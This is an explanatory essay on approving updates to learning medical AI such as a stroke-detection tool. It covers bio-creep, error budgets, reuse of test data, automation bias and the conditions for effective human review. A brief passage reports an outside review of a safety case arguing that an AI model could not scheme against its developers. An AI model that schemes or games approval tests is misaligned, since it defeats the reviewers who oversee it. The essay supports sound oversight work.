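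The reviewer can still run both states on last month's scans, count the alerts for each scanner, and ask a specialist to look at the scans on which the states disagree. This should expose a gross failure, and it may expose a problem that affects only this hospital and that the manufacturer might never notice, such as poor results on its oldest scanner. To catch problems this check would miss, the manufacturer could supply a large set of test scans from many hospitals and software that blocks any state that fails on them. Without such a test, the hospital's approval would show little more than that the new state isn't obviously broken.

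The FDA also accepts the idea of updates that differ between hospitals, if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. In its ventilator example, however, the manufacturer retrains and validates the model, so the hospital doesn't have to judge it alone.

### Who judges the later versions?

Advance approval lets developers fix problems sooner. Suppose the developer discovers that the stroke tool misses 40% of strokes on blurry scans. If its retraining plan is already authorised, the developer can release a better version as soon as it passes the agreed tests. Otherwise, the developer may have to prepare a submission and wait for a decision while hospitals keep using the old version.

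A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. A developer who has spent three months on a version that loses 3 points of sensitivity will be tempted to argue that the loss is acceptable. If the plan allows a loss of only 2 points, the developer can't release that version under it. Plans also prompt reviewers to think about a product's whole life cycle and not only the version in front of them, FDA official Krueger said, according to RAPS.

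The FDA is leaving later judgments to the manufacturer, which profits from releasing the update. A numerical pass mark leaves little to argue about, but the manufacturer has more freedom in choosing which hospitals supply the test scans, settling disagreements between the experts who label them, and deciding whether a failed test deserves a repeat. A series of generous decisions could turn a failure into a pass without anyone falsifying a result. Boeing was also judging its own change when it decided that the expanded MCAS needed no further simulator tests.

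A plan can become outdated even if the manufacturer follows it carefully. If surgeons learn to remove clots from smaller vessels, detecting those clots will become more important. A plan that tests only for blockages in large vessels would keep passing versions of the tool that miss patients whom doctors could now treat.

Regulators could keep more of the judgment without reviewing every update in full. An independent laboratory could hold the test scans and run the acceptance tests, so the manufacturer couldn't choose the scans or learn from them. The manufacturer could also send the FDA each version's results on the day of release. The FDA wouldn't have to approve each version, but it could ask questions if version 1.8 passed by a much smaller margin than version 1.1.

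## Can a series of passed reviews make a system worse?

Suppose the stroke tool goes from version 1.0 to version 1.8 in two years, and each update legitimately passes a test of whether it is at most slightly worse than the version before. Version 1.8 can still be much worse than version 1.0, because eight slight losses add up. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

The name comes from drug trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. Researchers might show that drug B is no worse than drug A, and later that drug C is no worse than drug B, without testing C against A. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the old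 one's effect. If each trial uses the latest drug as its standard, C might have only a quarter of A's effect. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's own trials against a placebo.

Feng and colleagues studied the same problem in medical software that learns. They consider the risk greater for this software than for drugs, because developers can change it much faster than companies can change a drug.

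### Eight acceptable updates

Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if no measure falls by more than the margin and at least one measure improves. If m is a measure such as sensitivity and ε is its margin, then

- m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε for every measure, and
- m(new) > m(old) for at least one measure.

The margin allows useful trade-offs. An update that halves the false alerts and misses one more stroke in 1,000 may well be worth having, but nobody could approve it if the margin were zero.

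In one of their simulations, each update loses half the margin on one measure and gains a quarter of it on the other, and the two measures switch roles with each update. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the loss is 2.5 points and the gain is 1.25. If the stroke tool followed this pattern, it would change as follows.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87% | 89% |
| 1.1 | 84.5% | 90.25% |
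| 1.2 | 85.75% | 87.75% |
| 1.4 | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.8 | 82% | 84% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after eight updates sensitivity and specificity are both 5 percentage points lower. In 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a blockage, version 1.8 misses 18 blockages, up from 13 before the updates, and raises 144 false alerts, up from 99.

A series of acceptable replacements can make a system worse. Version 1.1 is an acceptable replacement for 1.0, and 1.2 for 1.1, but 1.2 is worse than 1.0 on both measures. This couldn't happen if each version were better than the one before it on both measures, because 1.2 would then have to be better than 1.0.

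A developer can produce such a series without meaning to. Feng and colleagues mention developers who make a product cheaper or simpler by using fewer inputs, or who repeatedly fit their models too closely to the training data. They also note that manufacturers can profit from change for its own sake, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and a "new and improved" version may sell better.

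An update that makes the system worse can also pass by luck. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is worse by the full margin, and the developer submits 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

### Which earlier version should an update have to match?

A regulator that accepts every update has no protection. Testing each update against the latest approved version stops sudden losses but allows bio-creep. Testing against version 1.0 limits the total loss to one margin, apart from updates that pass by luck, but it doesn't protect improvements. If the tool has reached a sensitivity of 95%, the next version could drop to 83% and still pass, because 83% is within 5 points of the original 87%, as long as its specificity is above 89%.

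Making both comparisons, as the FDA recommends for PCCPs, is better than making either alone, but a tool that has improved to 95% could still lose most of that gain a little at a time.

Feng and colleagues propose testing each update against every version approved so far. Sensitivity then can't fall more than one margin below the best level of any approved version, unless a test gives a wrong result. In the eight-update example, version 1.2 would fail the test against version 1.0, and the decline would stop there.

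To deal with luck, they also limit the *bad approval count*. An approval is bad if the new version isn't an acceptable replacement for every version approved earlier. The count is the number of bad approvals to expect within a window of time. In their simulations the window was 15 steps, with one proposal at each step, and the limit was 0.2, which means at most one bad approval in every five windows on average. The limit works as an error budget:

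1. The developer proposes a version and freezes it.
2. A program gives the proposal a share of the error budget. This share is the highest chance it may have of passing wrongly, and the shares in any window may add up to at most 0.2.
3. As results from new patients arrive, the program tests the proposal against the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first test it doesn't pass.
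4. A proposal that passes every test replaces the current version. Otherwise it can wait for more data, up to a time limit.
5. When the tests drop out of the window, the proposal's share returns to the budget.

The program doesn't have to divide a share among the comparisons. Suppose a proposal is acceptable compared with versions 1.0 and 1.1 but not with 1.2. It can be approved only by wrongly passing the test against 1.2, and the chance of that is at most that share, however many other tests there are.

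If the program divided the budget evenly among 15 proposals, each would get about 1.3%, so an update would need stronger evidence than in an ordinary test at 5%. For a tool with one proposal a quarter, 15 proposals take almost four years, and the budget allows about one bad approval every 19 years on average. A tool with weekly proposals could have one about every year and a half. Because the budget limits bad approvals per proposal, a developer who proposes updates more often can have more bad approvals per year.

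An endless window would limit the lifetime total, but no share would ever return to the budget, and eventually even good updates would have almost no chance of passing. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant of the rule that lets a developer earn extra budget by proving that a new version is superior to the last one that earned such credit. They don't give credit for approvals alone, because a developer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

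### How the rules performed

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation below, the proposals deteriorated steadily for 200 steps. In the second, which lasted 100 steps, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. The approval counts here are one lower than the published counts, which include the original model.

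| Rule | Steady deterioration: final sensitivity | Updates approved | Alternating: final sensitivity | Updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Accept everything | not reported | not reported | 71.1% | 98 |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 8.9 | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 1.2 | 74.9% | 42.4 |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 1.0 | 79.9% | 1.9 |

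Under steady deterioration, comparing each version with the previous one let sensitivity fall by 7.3 points and specificity by almost as much. Comparing with the first version worked about as well as the more complicated controlled rule. In the alternating simulation, comparing with the first version worked poorly because, after the early improvements, later versions could get much worse and still pass. Comparing with the previous version did slightly better than the controlled rule. Only the controlled rule did well in both simulations, which is the best argument for it, since a regulator doesn't know in advance what a developer will propose.

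When updates are good, a cautious approval rule makes patients wait longer for better versions. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data for 40 steps. Accepting every update and using the controlled rule both ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% with every update accepted and only 82.5% under the controlled rule. Most of this gap came from requiring a test at all, since testing each update against the last version averaged 84.0%. Freezing the original model was far worse, at 57.4%.

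These figures come from simulated developers, and some of the simulations were designed to provoke errors. Real series of updates are hard to find. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had any reported update with new data. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes real updates to clinical prediction models as generally one-off and improvised. The simulations show that bio-creep can happen under plausible rules, but they don't show how common it will be.

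### When conditions change

The error budget works only if a version that is better during the test stays better afterwards. Feng and colleagues tested this by letting every version's performance rise and fall over time. When all versions rose and fell together, the controlled rule still worked, because the ranking of the versions stayed the same.

They then shifted the cycles so that each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. A proposal could pass during its good period and replace a version that was about to become the better one again. At the end, sensitivity was 63.3% under the controlled rule and 77.3% for the unchanged model, although the rule had approved fewer than one update per run on average. The 14-point gap is partly due to when the simulation stopped. Averaged over time, sensitivity was 68.7% under the rule and 71.2% for the unchanged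 model.

Something similar could happen to the stroke tool if an update made it better at reading scans from one make of scanner and worse at reading scans from another. If most of the test scans came from the first make, the update would pass, and it would do harm once hospitals used more of the second.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method for changing conditions. It doesn't rely on a single approval rule. A program runs several at once, from accepting everything to never using the model, and gives each a weight. After every batch of patients with known outcomes, the program updates the weights:

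new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

Here the loss measures how badly the rule's choice of model did on that batch, and λ sets how quickly the weights respond. Suppose λ is 1.6 and two rules start with equal weights, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 on each batch. The better rule has 58% of the weight after one batch and 83% after five. If conditions change and the other rule starts doing better, the weights move back towards it.

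The system can also decline to answer and refer the patient to a human expert, which counts as a fixed loss. This option lets the method guarantee that the average loss stays within a chosen margin of that fixed loss, as long as conditions change by no more than a stated amount at each step. The guarantee can be loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the fixed loss.

Feng ran the method in four simulated settings, two with stable conditions and two with changing ones. The best of four fixed rules differed between settings, but the method with 12 candidate rules did at least as well as the best one in every setting.

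She also tried the method on ten years of intensive care records, to predict which patients would die in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period, while the method kept the average loss at about 0.08. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, where a model predicted each reviewer's rating, a locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Refusing all updates is therefore not safe either.

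The method still needs correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients at every step, and it tracks only one measure of performance. It would also be awkward to certify, because the hospital runs a weighted blend of versions whose weights change with every batch, leaving no fixed version for a reviewer to approve.

### Using the same test scans again

The error budget assumes that the developer tests each proposal on patients who arrived after the proposal was frozen. A developer with one expensive set of test scans will want to reuse it, even though each result reveals a little about what performs well on those scans. According to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the agency and the University of California, San Francisco began a project in December 2020 on both declining performance and the reuse of a central test set.

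Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned from test results in this way. They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, whenever one passed, went further in the same direction. Each test had a 10% error rate, but there was a 75% chance that at least one harmful change would pass. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the tests, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

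One proposed remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. The second proposal can then depend on one yes-or-no result, the third on two, and so on, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible proposals over 15 tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of a wrongful approval equally among them. Each then has about one chance in 330,000 of passing wrongly, but a test this strict also rejects many good updates.

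Feng, Pennello and colleagues found less wasteful corrections. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. The corrections also account for successive versions making many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer separate chances of a lucky pass in a run of tests. The best method also requires the developer to specify in advance how it would retrain the model without seeing any test results. In a simulation with 15 tests on the same 800 cases, about 2 updates passed under the simplest correction and about 5.5 under the best new method, with final AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

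An honest developer needs to know which patients an update failed on, and can't learn that from a bare yes or no. An independent laboratory that held the scans could at least show the reviewer the full results. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a version of this in China, where approved laboratories use certified test sets that manufacturers can't see, though the use of these sets is optional.

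Picking the best of many candidates by their scores on one dataset is also a form of reuse. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) checked such choices on separate data. Depending on the collection of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that had raised the validation score brought no improvement on the new data. The share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above 2 points. This single-author preprint counts ties as failures, so some of these updates left performance unchanged rather than making it worse. Even so, a reviewer should be most suspicious of small gains, which frequent retraining tends to produce.

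Sunaryono's solution is to divide the data into three parts, use two to choose the update and the third to judge it, and then rotate the parts. An update passes only if the lower confidence limit on its gain exceeds a set minimum. With this method, the share of accepted updates that were false improvements fell to 1.7% or less.

A developer who can generate new test cases by computer does not need to reuse old ones. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study AI agents that analyse data to answer a question, such as whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount of the active substance. For each update to an agent, they simulate new studies in which the right answer is known to be no, and count how often the agent answers yes.

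The error budget in this method covers the agent's whole lifetime. Apart from a small reserve, the budget is divided so that update number r gets a share of 6/(π²r²), which is 61% for the first update, 15% for the second and 0.6% for the tenth. The total never exceeds the budget, however many updates there are. Feng and colleagues had to use a limited window because smaller shares require more evidence, and evidence from patients is scarce. Simulated studies need only computing time, and the number required grows slowly as the shares shrink.

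Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents, each through ten rounds of updates proposed by a language model. The target was an error rate of 5%. Without the checks, error rates reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. With the checks, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The guarantee covers only real studies that resemble the simulated ones. It would be much weaker for the stroke tool, because a simulated brain scan may lack the features that make real strokes hard to see.

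### What should a periodic human review compare?

Feng and colleagues accept that their rules can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could analyze the system comprehensively every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For the stroke tool, that would be one full review for every eight quarterly updates.

The value of the expert's review depends on the *reference version*, the earlier version that the expert compares with the current one. If the expert compares version 1.8 only with 1.7, the review repeats the last automatic test. Comparing it with 1.0 is better, but if the approved version then becomes the reference for the next review, bio-creep can continue more slowly. With a margin of 2 points per review, five reviews could let through a total loss of 10 points. The expert should therefore keep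 version 1.0 as a permanent reference and add the best version approved since then as a second reference.

China's rules illustrate the difficulty. According to Liu and Yu, an update that only adds training data needs a new submission if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer handles it internally. Comparing each update with the last registered version is sensible, because small losses between registrations add up until they are large enough to detect. But a manufacturer with a small test set would seldom find a significant difference, and so would have to submit fewer updates. A non-inferiority test would close this loophole. The rule also requires a submission when an update clearly improves performance, since that is a significant difference too.

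A review every two years can detect losses that the quarterly tests were too small to find. Suppose each quarterly test uses 930 new strokes, about enough for a margin of 2 points. Eight quarters provide about 7,400 strokes, enough for a margin of 1 point even if versions 1.0 and 1.8 disagree on 12% of them, twice the rate assumed for a single update. This works only if the developer has kept those scans out of training and the expert runs both versions on all of them.

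The scans themselves may also have changed in two years. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* separates improvement on current data (learning), shifts that come from the dataset (potential), and how well the model has preserved what it knew (retention). Suppose the expert finds these sensitivities:

| | Scans from two years ago | Scans from this year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 87% | 82% |
| Version 1.8 | 84% | 87% |

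The updates have gained 5 points on the new scans, but the tool has lost 3 points on the old ones. Because the scans have become harder, each version scores 87% on the scans of its own time, and anyone who compared only those two results would conclude that nothing had changed. If the old scans came from a scanner that every hospital has since replaced, the loss hardly matters. If some hospitals still use that scanner, their patients are worse off than they were with version 1.0, and the expert could ask the developer to restore the old version there.

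The expert should also see the proposals that failed. Eight approvals from eight proposals are better evidence than eight approvals from 80, because with 80 attempts a few harmful updates would probably pass by chance. The expert also has to ask whether the margin and the choice of measures are still right, since the automatic tests can't check either. A loss of 2 points may have been tolerable when radiologists read every scan within minutes, but not if hospitals now rely on the alerts.

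These comparisons require old versions that still run. If the developer has deleted version 1.0, or changed the surrounding software so that version 1.0 no longer works, the expert has only its published score on older scans. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to archive every approved version in working order, along with the test scans and the results of every proposal.

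## Do human reviewers catch bad updates?

Every approval procedure relies on people at some point, to accept a change plan, decide whether to repeat a failed test, or compare version 1.8 with version 1.0. The protection this gives depends on how often those people notice a bad update. No experiment seems to have measured that directly. Most research on human oversight is about a different task, checking a single output.

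A doctor checking an alert from the stroke tool may have only a minute, but she can look for the blockage on the scan herself, and a few days later she will probably know whether the alert was right. A reviewer checking an update may have a week to read a file containing a description of the change, test results for both versions and perhaps an assurance case, but the file doesn't show a fault as directly as a scan shows a blockage. He may also never learn that he approved a bad version, because a single hospital can't tell a 2-point loss in sensitivity from chance.

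### People who check single outputs

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

A trial in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors follow wrong advice from AI, known as errors of commission. In Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those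 with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%. Their first-ranked diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors given planted errors still got about 62% of the other three right, though the bad advice did a lot of harm. Some of them may not have seen it, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy below its usual level.

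*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the study didn't use a real AI product.

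A second source of evidence may help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. They had both aids at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the other models' ratings.

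### Forty-one policies and a trial in child protection

Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms they use in public decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the functions these policies give them.

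An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "accept". Letting people override algorithms works badly because they tend to do it at the wrong times. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and were harsher toward Black defendants when they did. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, although policies that call for meaningful input usually assume that explanations will help. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also finds it awkward that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

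His second, political objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they should have rejected.

Green limits his argument to people who judge particular decisions. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it, and that the public or an elected body approve the justification. That approval is itself a review of written evidence. Green's findings are therefore strong evidence against relying on the doctor who checks alerts, but much weaker evidence against relying on the reviewer who approves a system. They don't show that the reviewer does any better. Green models his proposal on existing procedures, such as city ordinances on surveillance technology, but does not measure how often those procedures stop a bad system.

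Some field evidence is more encouraging about human reviewers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers didn't simply follow the score, and notes from their discussions suggest that having it let them think more about things it left out, such as a recent change in the family.

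Grimon and Mills randomised access to the algorithm, so the 21% shows that the algorithm helped the workers, but not that the workers improved on the algorithm. Testing that would have meant letting the algorithm decide alone for some families, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if it had, and found that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone. They think it may have been crucial that the workers had information the algorithm lacked and that they decided in a group.

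### From outputs to updates

Reviewers of an update have some advantages over all these people. They have more time, can ask colleagues, and can have the developer run another test, while a radiologist with a full waiting room can do little of this.

Other differences make the reviewer's task harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and a claim such as "sensitivity has not fallen by more than 2 points" is very hard to verify from a desk. The file also usually ends in a recommendation. If a summary page says that all tests passed, a reviewer can make both kinds of error, by accepting a pass that the detailed results contradict or by overlooking a risk that no test covered. The medical experiments probably apply best when a language model writes the summary, because the reviewer is then checking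 AI output, as the doctors in Pakistan did.

The closest evidence on judging a file comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued in a safety case that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Each member of an outside team read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Their pooled notes already included many of the problems that the team worked out over the next six weeks, and the readers could tell that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more problems on first reading. When the team reread its first notes at the end, it found a few significant doubts that the review had not developed. One was that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it tended to.

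This suggests that experienced people can find gaps in a written argument, that several readers find more gaps than a single reader does, and that reviewers should write down their doubts before starting a checklist. It doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knew how many the case contained. A gap in the argument also doesn't necessarily mean the system is faulty, since a safe system can have a badly argued case.

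Few reviewers of routine updates will have a team and six weeks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the manual review of assurance cases as slow and laborious. The reviewer may first have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and the people who write the cases often assume that the reviewer knows as much about the system as they do.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The experiments give no general answer, but research on human oversight can help identify what a reviewer would need to catch bad updates. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They wrote mainly about people who supervise a system in operation, but say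 that their definition can apply to other roles in AI development.

The reviewer needs the power to stop an update by refusing to sign it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where software can ship despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. For the stroke tool, the release system could block the installation of any version the reviewer hasn't approved. The company can test this by having the reviewer reject a harmless update without warning, then checking whether any hospital receives it.

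Sterz and colleagues require the reviewer to have access to relevant knowledge, but only enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The reviewer of the stroke tool doesn't need to understand the weights, but he does need to know which data changed, how the tool performs on each make of scanner, which assumptions the update affects, and how many earlier candidates failed. The developer decides most of what goes into the file, so this condition is the easiest to undermine without anyone noticing. What the reviewer can know also depends on how much access he has to the model itself.

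*Self-control.* A person has to be able to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that the mind wanders. An update reviewer has a similar problem if 49 files out of 50 are fine. People have good reason to pay less attention to a system that works reliably, and over time this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness. A company can limit how many files a reviewer handles in a day, but reviewing sound files will still be dull.

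The reviewer must have *fitting intentions*, meaning he must want to prevent harm, and a second role can conflict with this. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. A release manager who signs off on the safety of version 1.5 has the same conflict if his bonus depends on shipping it by the end of the quarter.

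Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers some of this ground. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the circumstances, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
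- stop the system.

The last two items give people power, while the items on understanding and interpretation concern knowledge. Sterz and colleagues find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions, though the Act's penalties give companies a motive to comply. They also think the item on automation bias is out of place, because tiredness, motivation and other biases matter too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. Awareness of the bias is also a weak remedy, since planted errors misled many of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had just spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output critically.

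The main limitation of Article 14 for approving updates is that it concerns a system in use. It helps the doctor who receives the alerts, but it doesn't give the person who approves version 1.5 any particular evidence, time or authority. In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models. They found that researchers call for human oversight without specifying who should review, what evidence reviewers should use, or what authority they should have to overrule. A developer could easily specify all three in a change plan.

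### What a reviewer adds, in numbers

Suppose 200 updates a year pass a company's automatic tests and go to its reviewer, and 2% of them, or 4, are bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad updates lets through 0.8 a year on average, while one who approves everything lets through all 4.

The careful reviewer therefore prevents 3.2 bad updates a year, which is well worth a salary if each would have reached hundreds of hospitals. But each of the year's 200 updates still has a 0.4% chance of being both bad and approved, so the chance that at least one bad update is approved in a year is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

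The 80% is also optimistic if the reviewer mostly reads the results of the tests that the update has already passed. Suppose no patient in the test set has a metal implant, and the update makes the tool worse for such patients. The report shows a clean pass, and it will still show a clean pass if he reads it twice. Let N be the number of updates, b the share that are bad, v the share of bad updates whose fault is visible somewhere in the file, and c the share of visible faults that the reviewer catches. Then

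bad updates released = N × b × (1 − v × c)

With N = 200, b = 2% and c = 80%, the results are as follows.

| Bad updates with a visible fault | Caught per year | Released per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Half | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| None | 0 | 4 |

If half the faults are visible, a second reviewer of equal skill who reads the same file reduces the number of bad updates released only from 2.4 to about 2.1, even if the two never discuss it. If the company instead gives the first reviewer new evidence, such as results from a hospital that supplied no training data, and this makes half of the hidden faults visible, the number falls to 1.6. The social workers in the child protection trial had this kind of advantage, since they knew things about the families that the algorithm didn't.

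Refusing updates can also do harm. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 196 good updates, he holds up about 10 a year. One of them might have fixed the tool's poor performance on blurry scans.

A company can't learn its reviewer's catch rate from ordinary work, because four bad updates a year are too few and it doesn't hear about most of the ones he misses. It could measure the rate by adding known bad updates to the queue and blocking their release. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted updates, his catch rate for faults of that kind is 80%, give or take about 11 points. The company would learn little about how well he catches faults that nobody thought to plant, but the result would still be far better evidence than a record of 200 signatures. Planted updates would also make his work less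 monotonous.

### Blame and control

Suppose an approved update harms patients because of a fault that the reviewer could not have seen in the file. His name is on the approval, so he is an obvious person to blame. Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

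In one example from Green, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies that supplied the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, two of whom were disciplined. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the suppliers had put it into use, and no investigator could have made it accurate.

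Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only for what they had the power, knowledge and self-control to affect. A reviewer who gets an hour per file and sees only the summary page doesn't meet this standard, even if he signs the approval. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash than participants who had one. If reviewers come to feel the same way about their signatures, they will probably check less.

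The case for naming a signatory is that it changes the reviewer's incentives before anything goes wrong. A reviewer who knows he may have to explain an approval has a reason to ask for the results on metal implants, and a better argument for waiting when his manager wants the release by Friday.

Psychologists have some evidence that accountability makes people check automation more carefully. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. But the researchers' own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so it may simply be that conscientious pilots feel more accountable and also check more. In a later experiment,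 *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did reduce such errors by holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Accountability can also discourage people from intervening. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to write a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. A company that asks its reviewer to justify refusals but not approvals will get more approvals. It should ask for written reasons for both, including what evidence he looked at and what he could not check. If the reviewer is to be responsible for what he signs, he also needs the authority to delay a release and enough time to use it.

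### Effective challenge in banks

American banks, which use statistical models to price loans and measure risk, have tried to build these conditions into their organisation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its central principle is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

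According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when a model's validators are separate from its developers and have no stake in its approval. Competence means enough technical skill to analyse the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. These three correspond closely to fitting intentions, knowledge and power in Sterz and colleagues' account, which also includes self-control, for which the guidance has no obvious counterpart.

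Such a process doesn't always work. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the risk of one of the bank's trading portfolios. The trading unit had exceeded its risk limit, and the new model roughly halved the measured risk. Later that year the portfolio lost more than $6 billion. The bank's own inquiry found a spreadsheet error that had understated the risk, and faulted the review that preceded approval. The reviewers worked outside the trading unit but still didn't check the spreadsheets closely enough.

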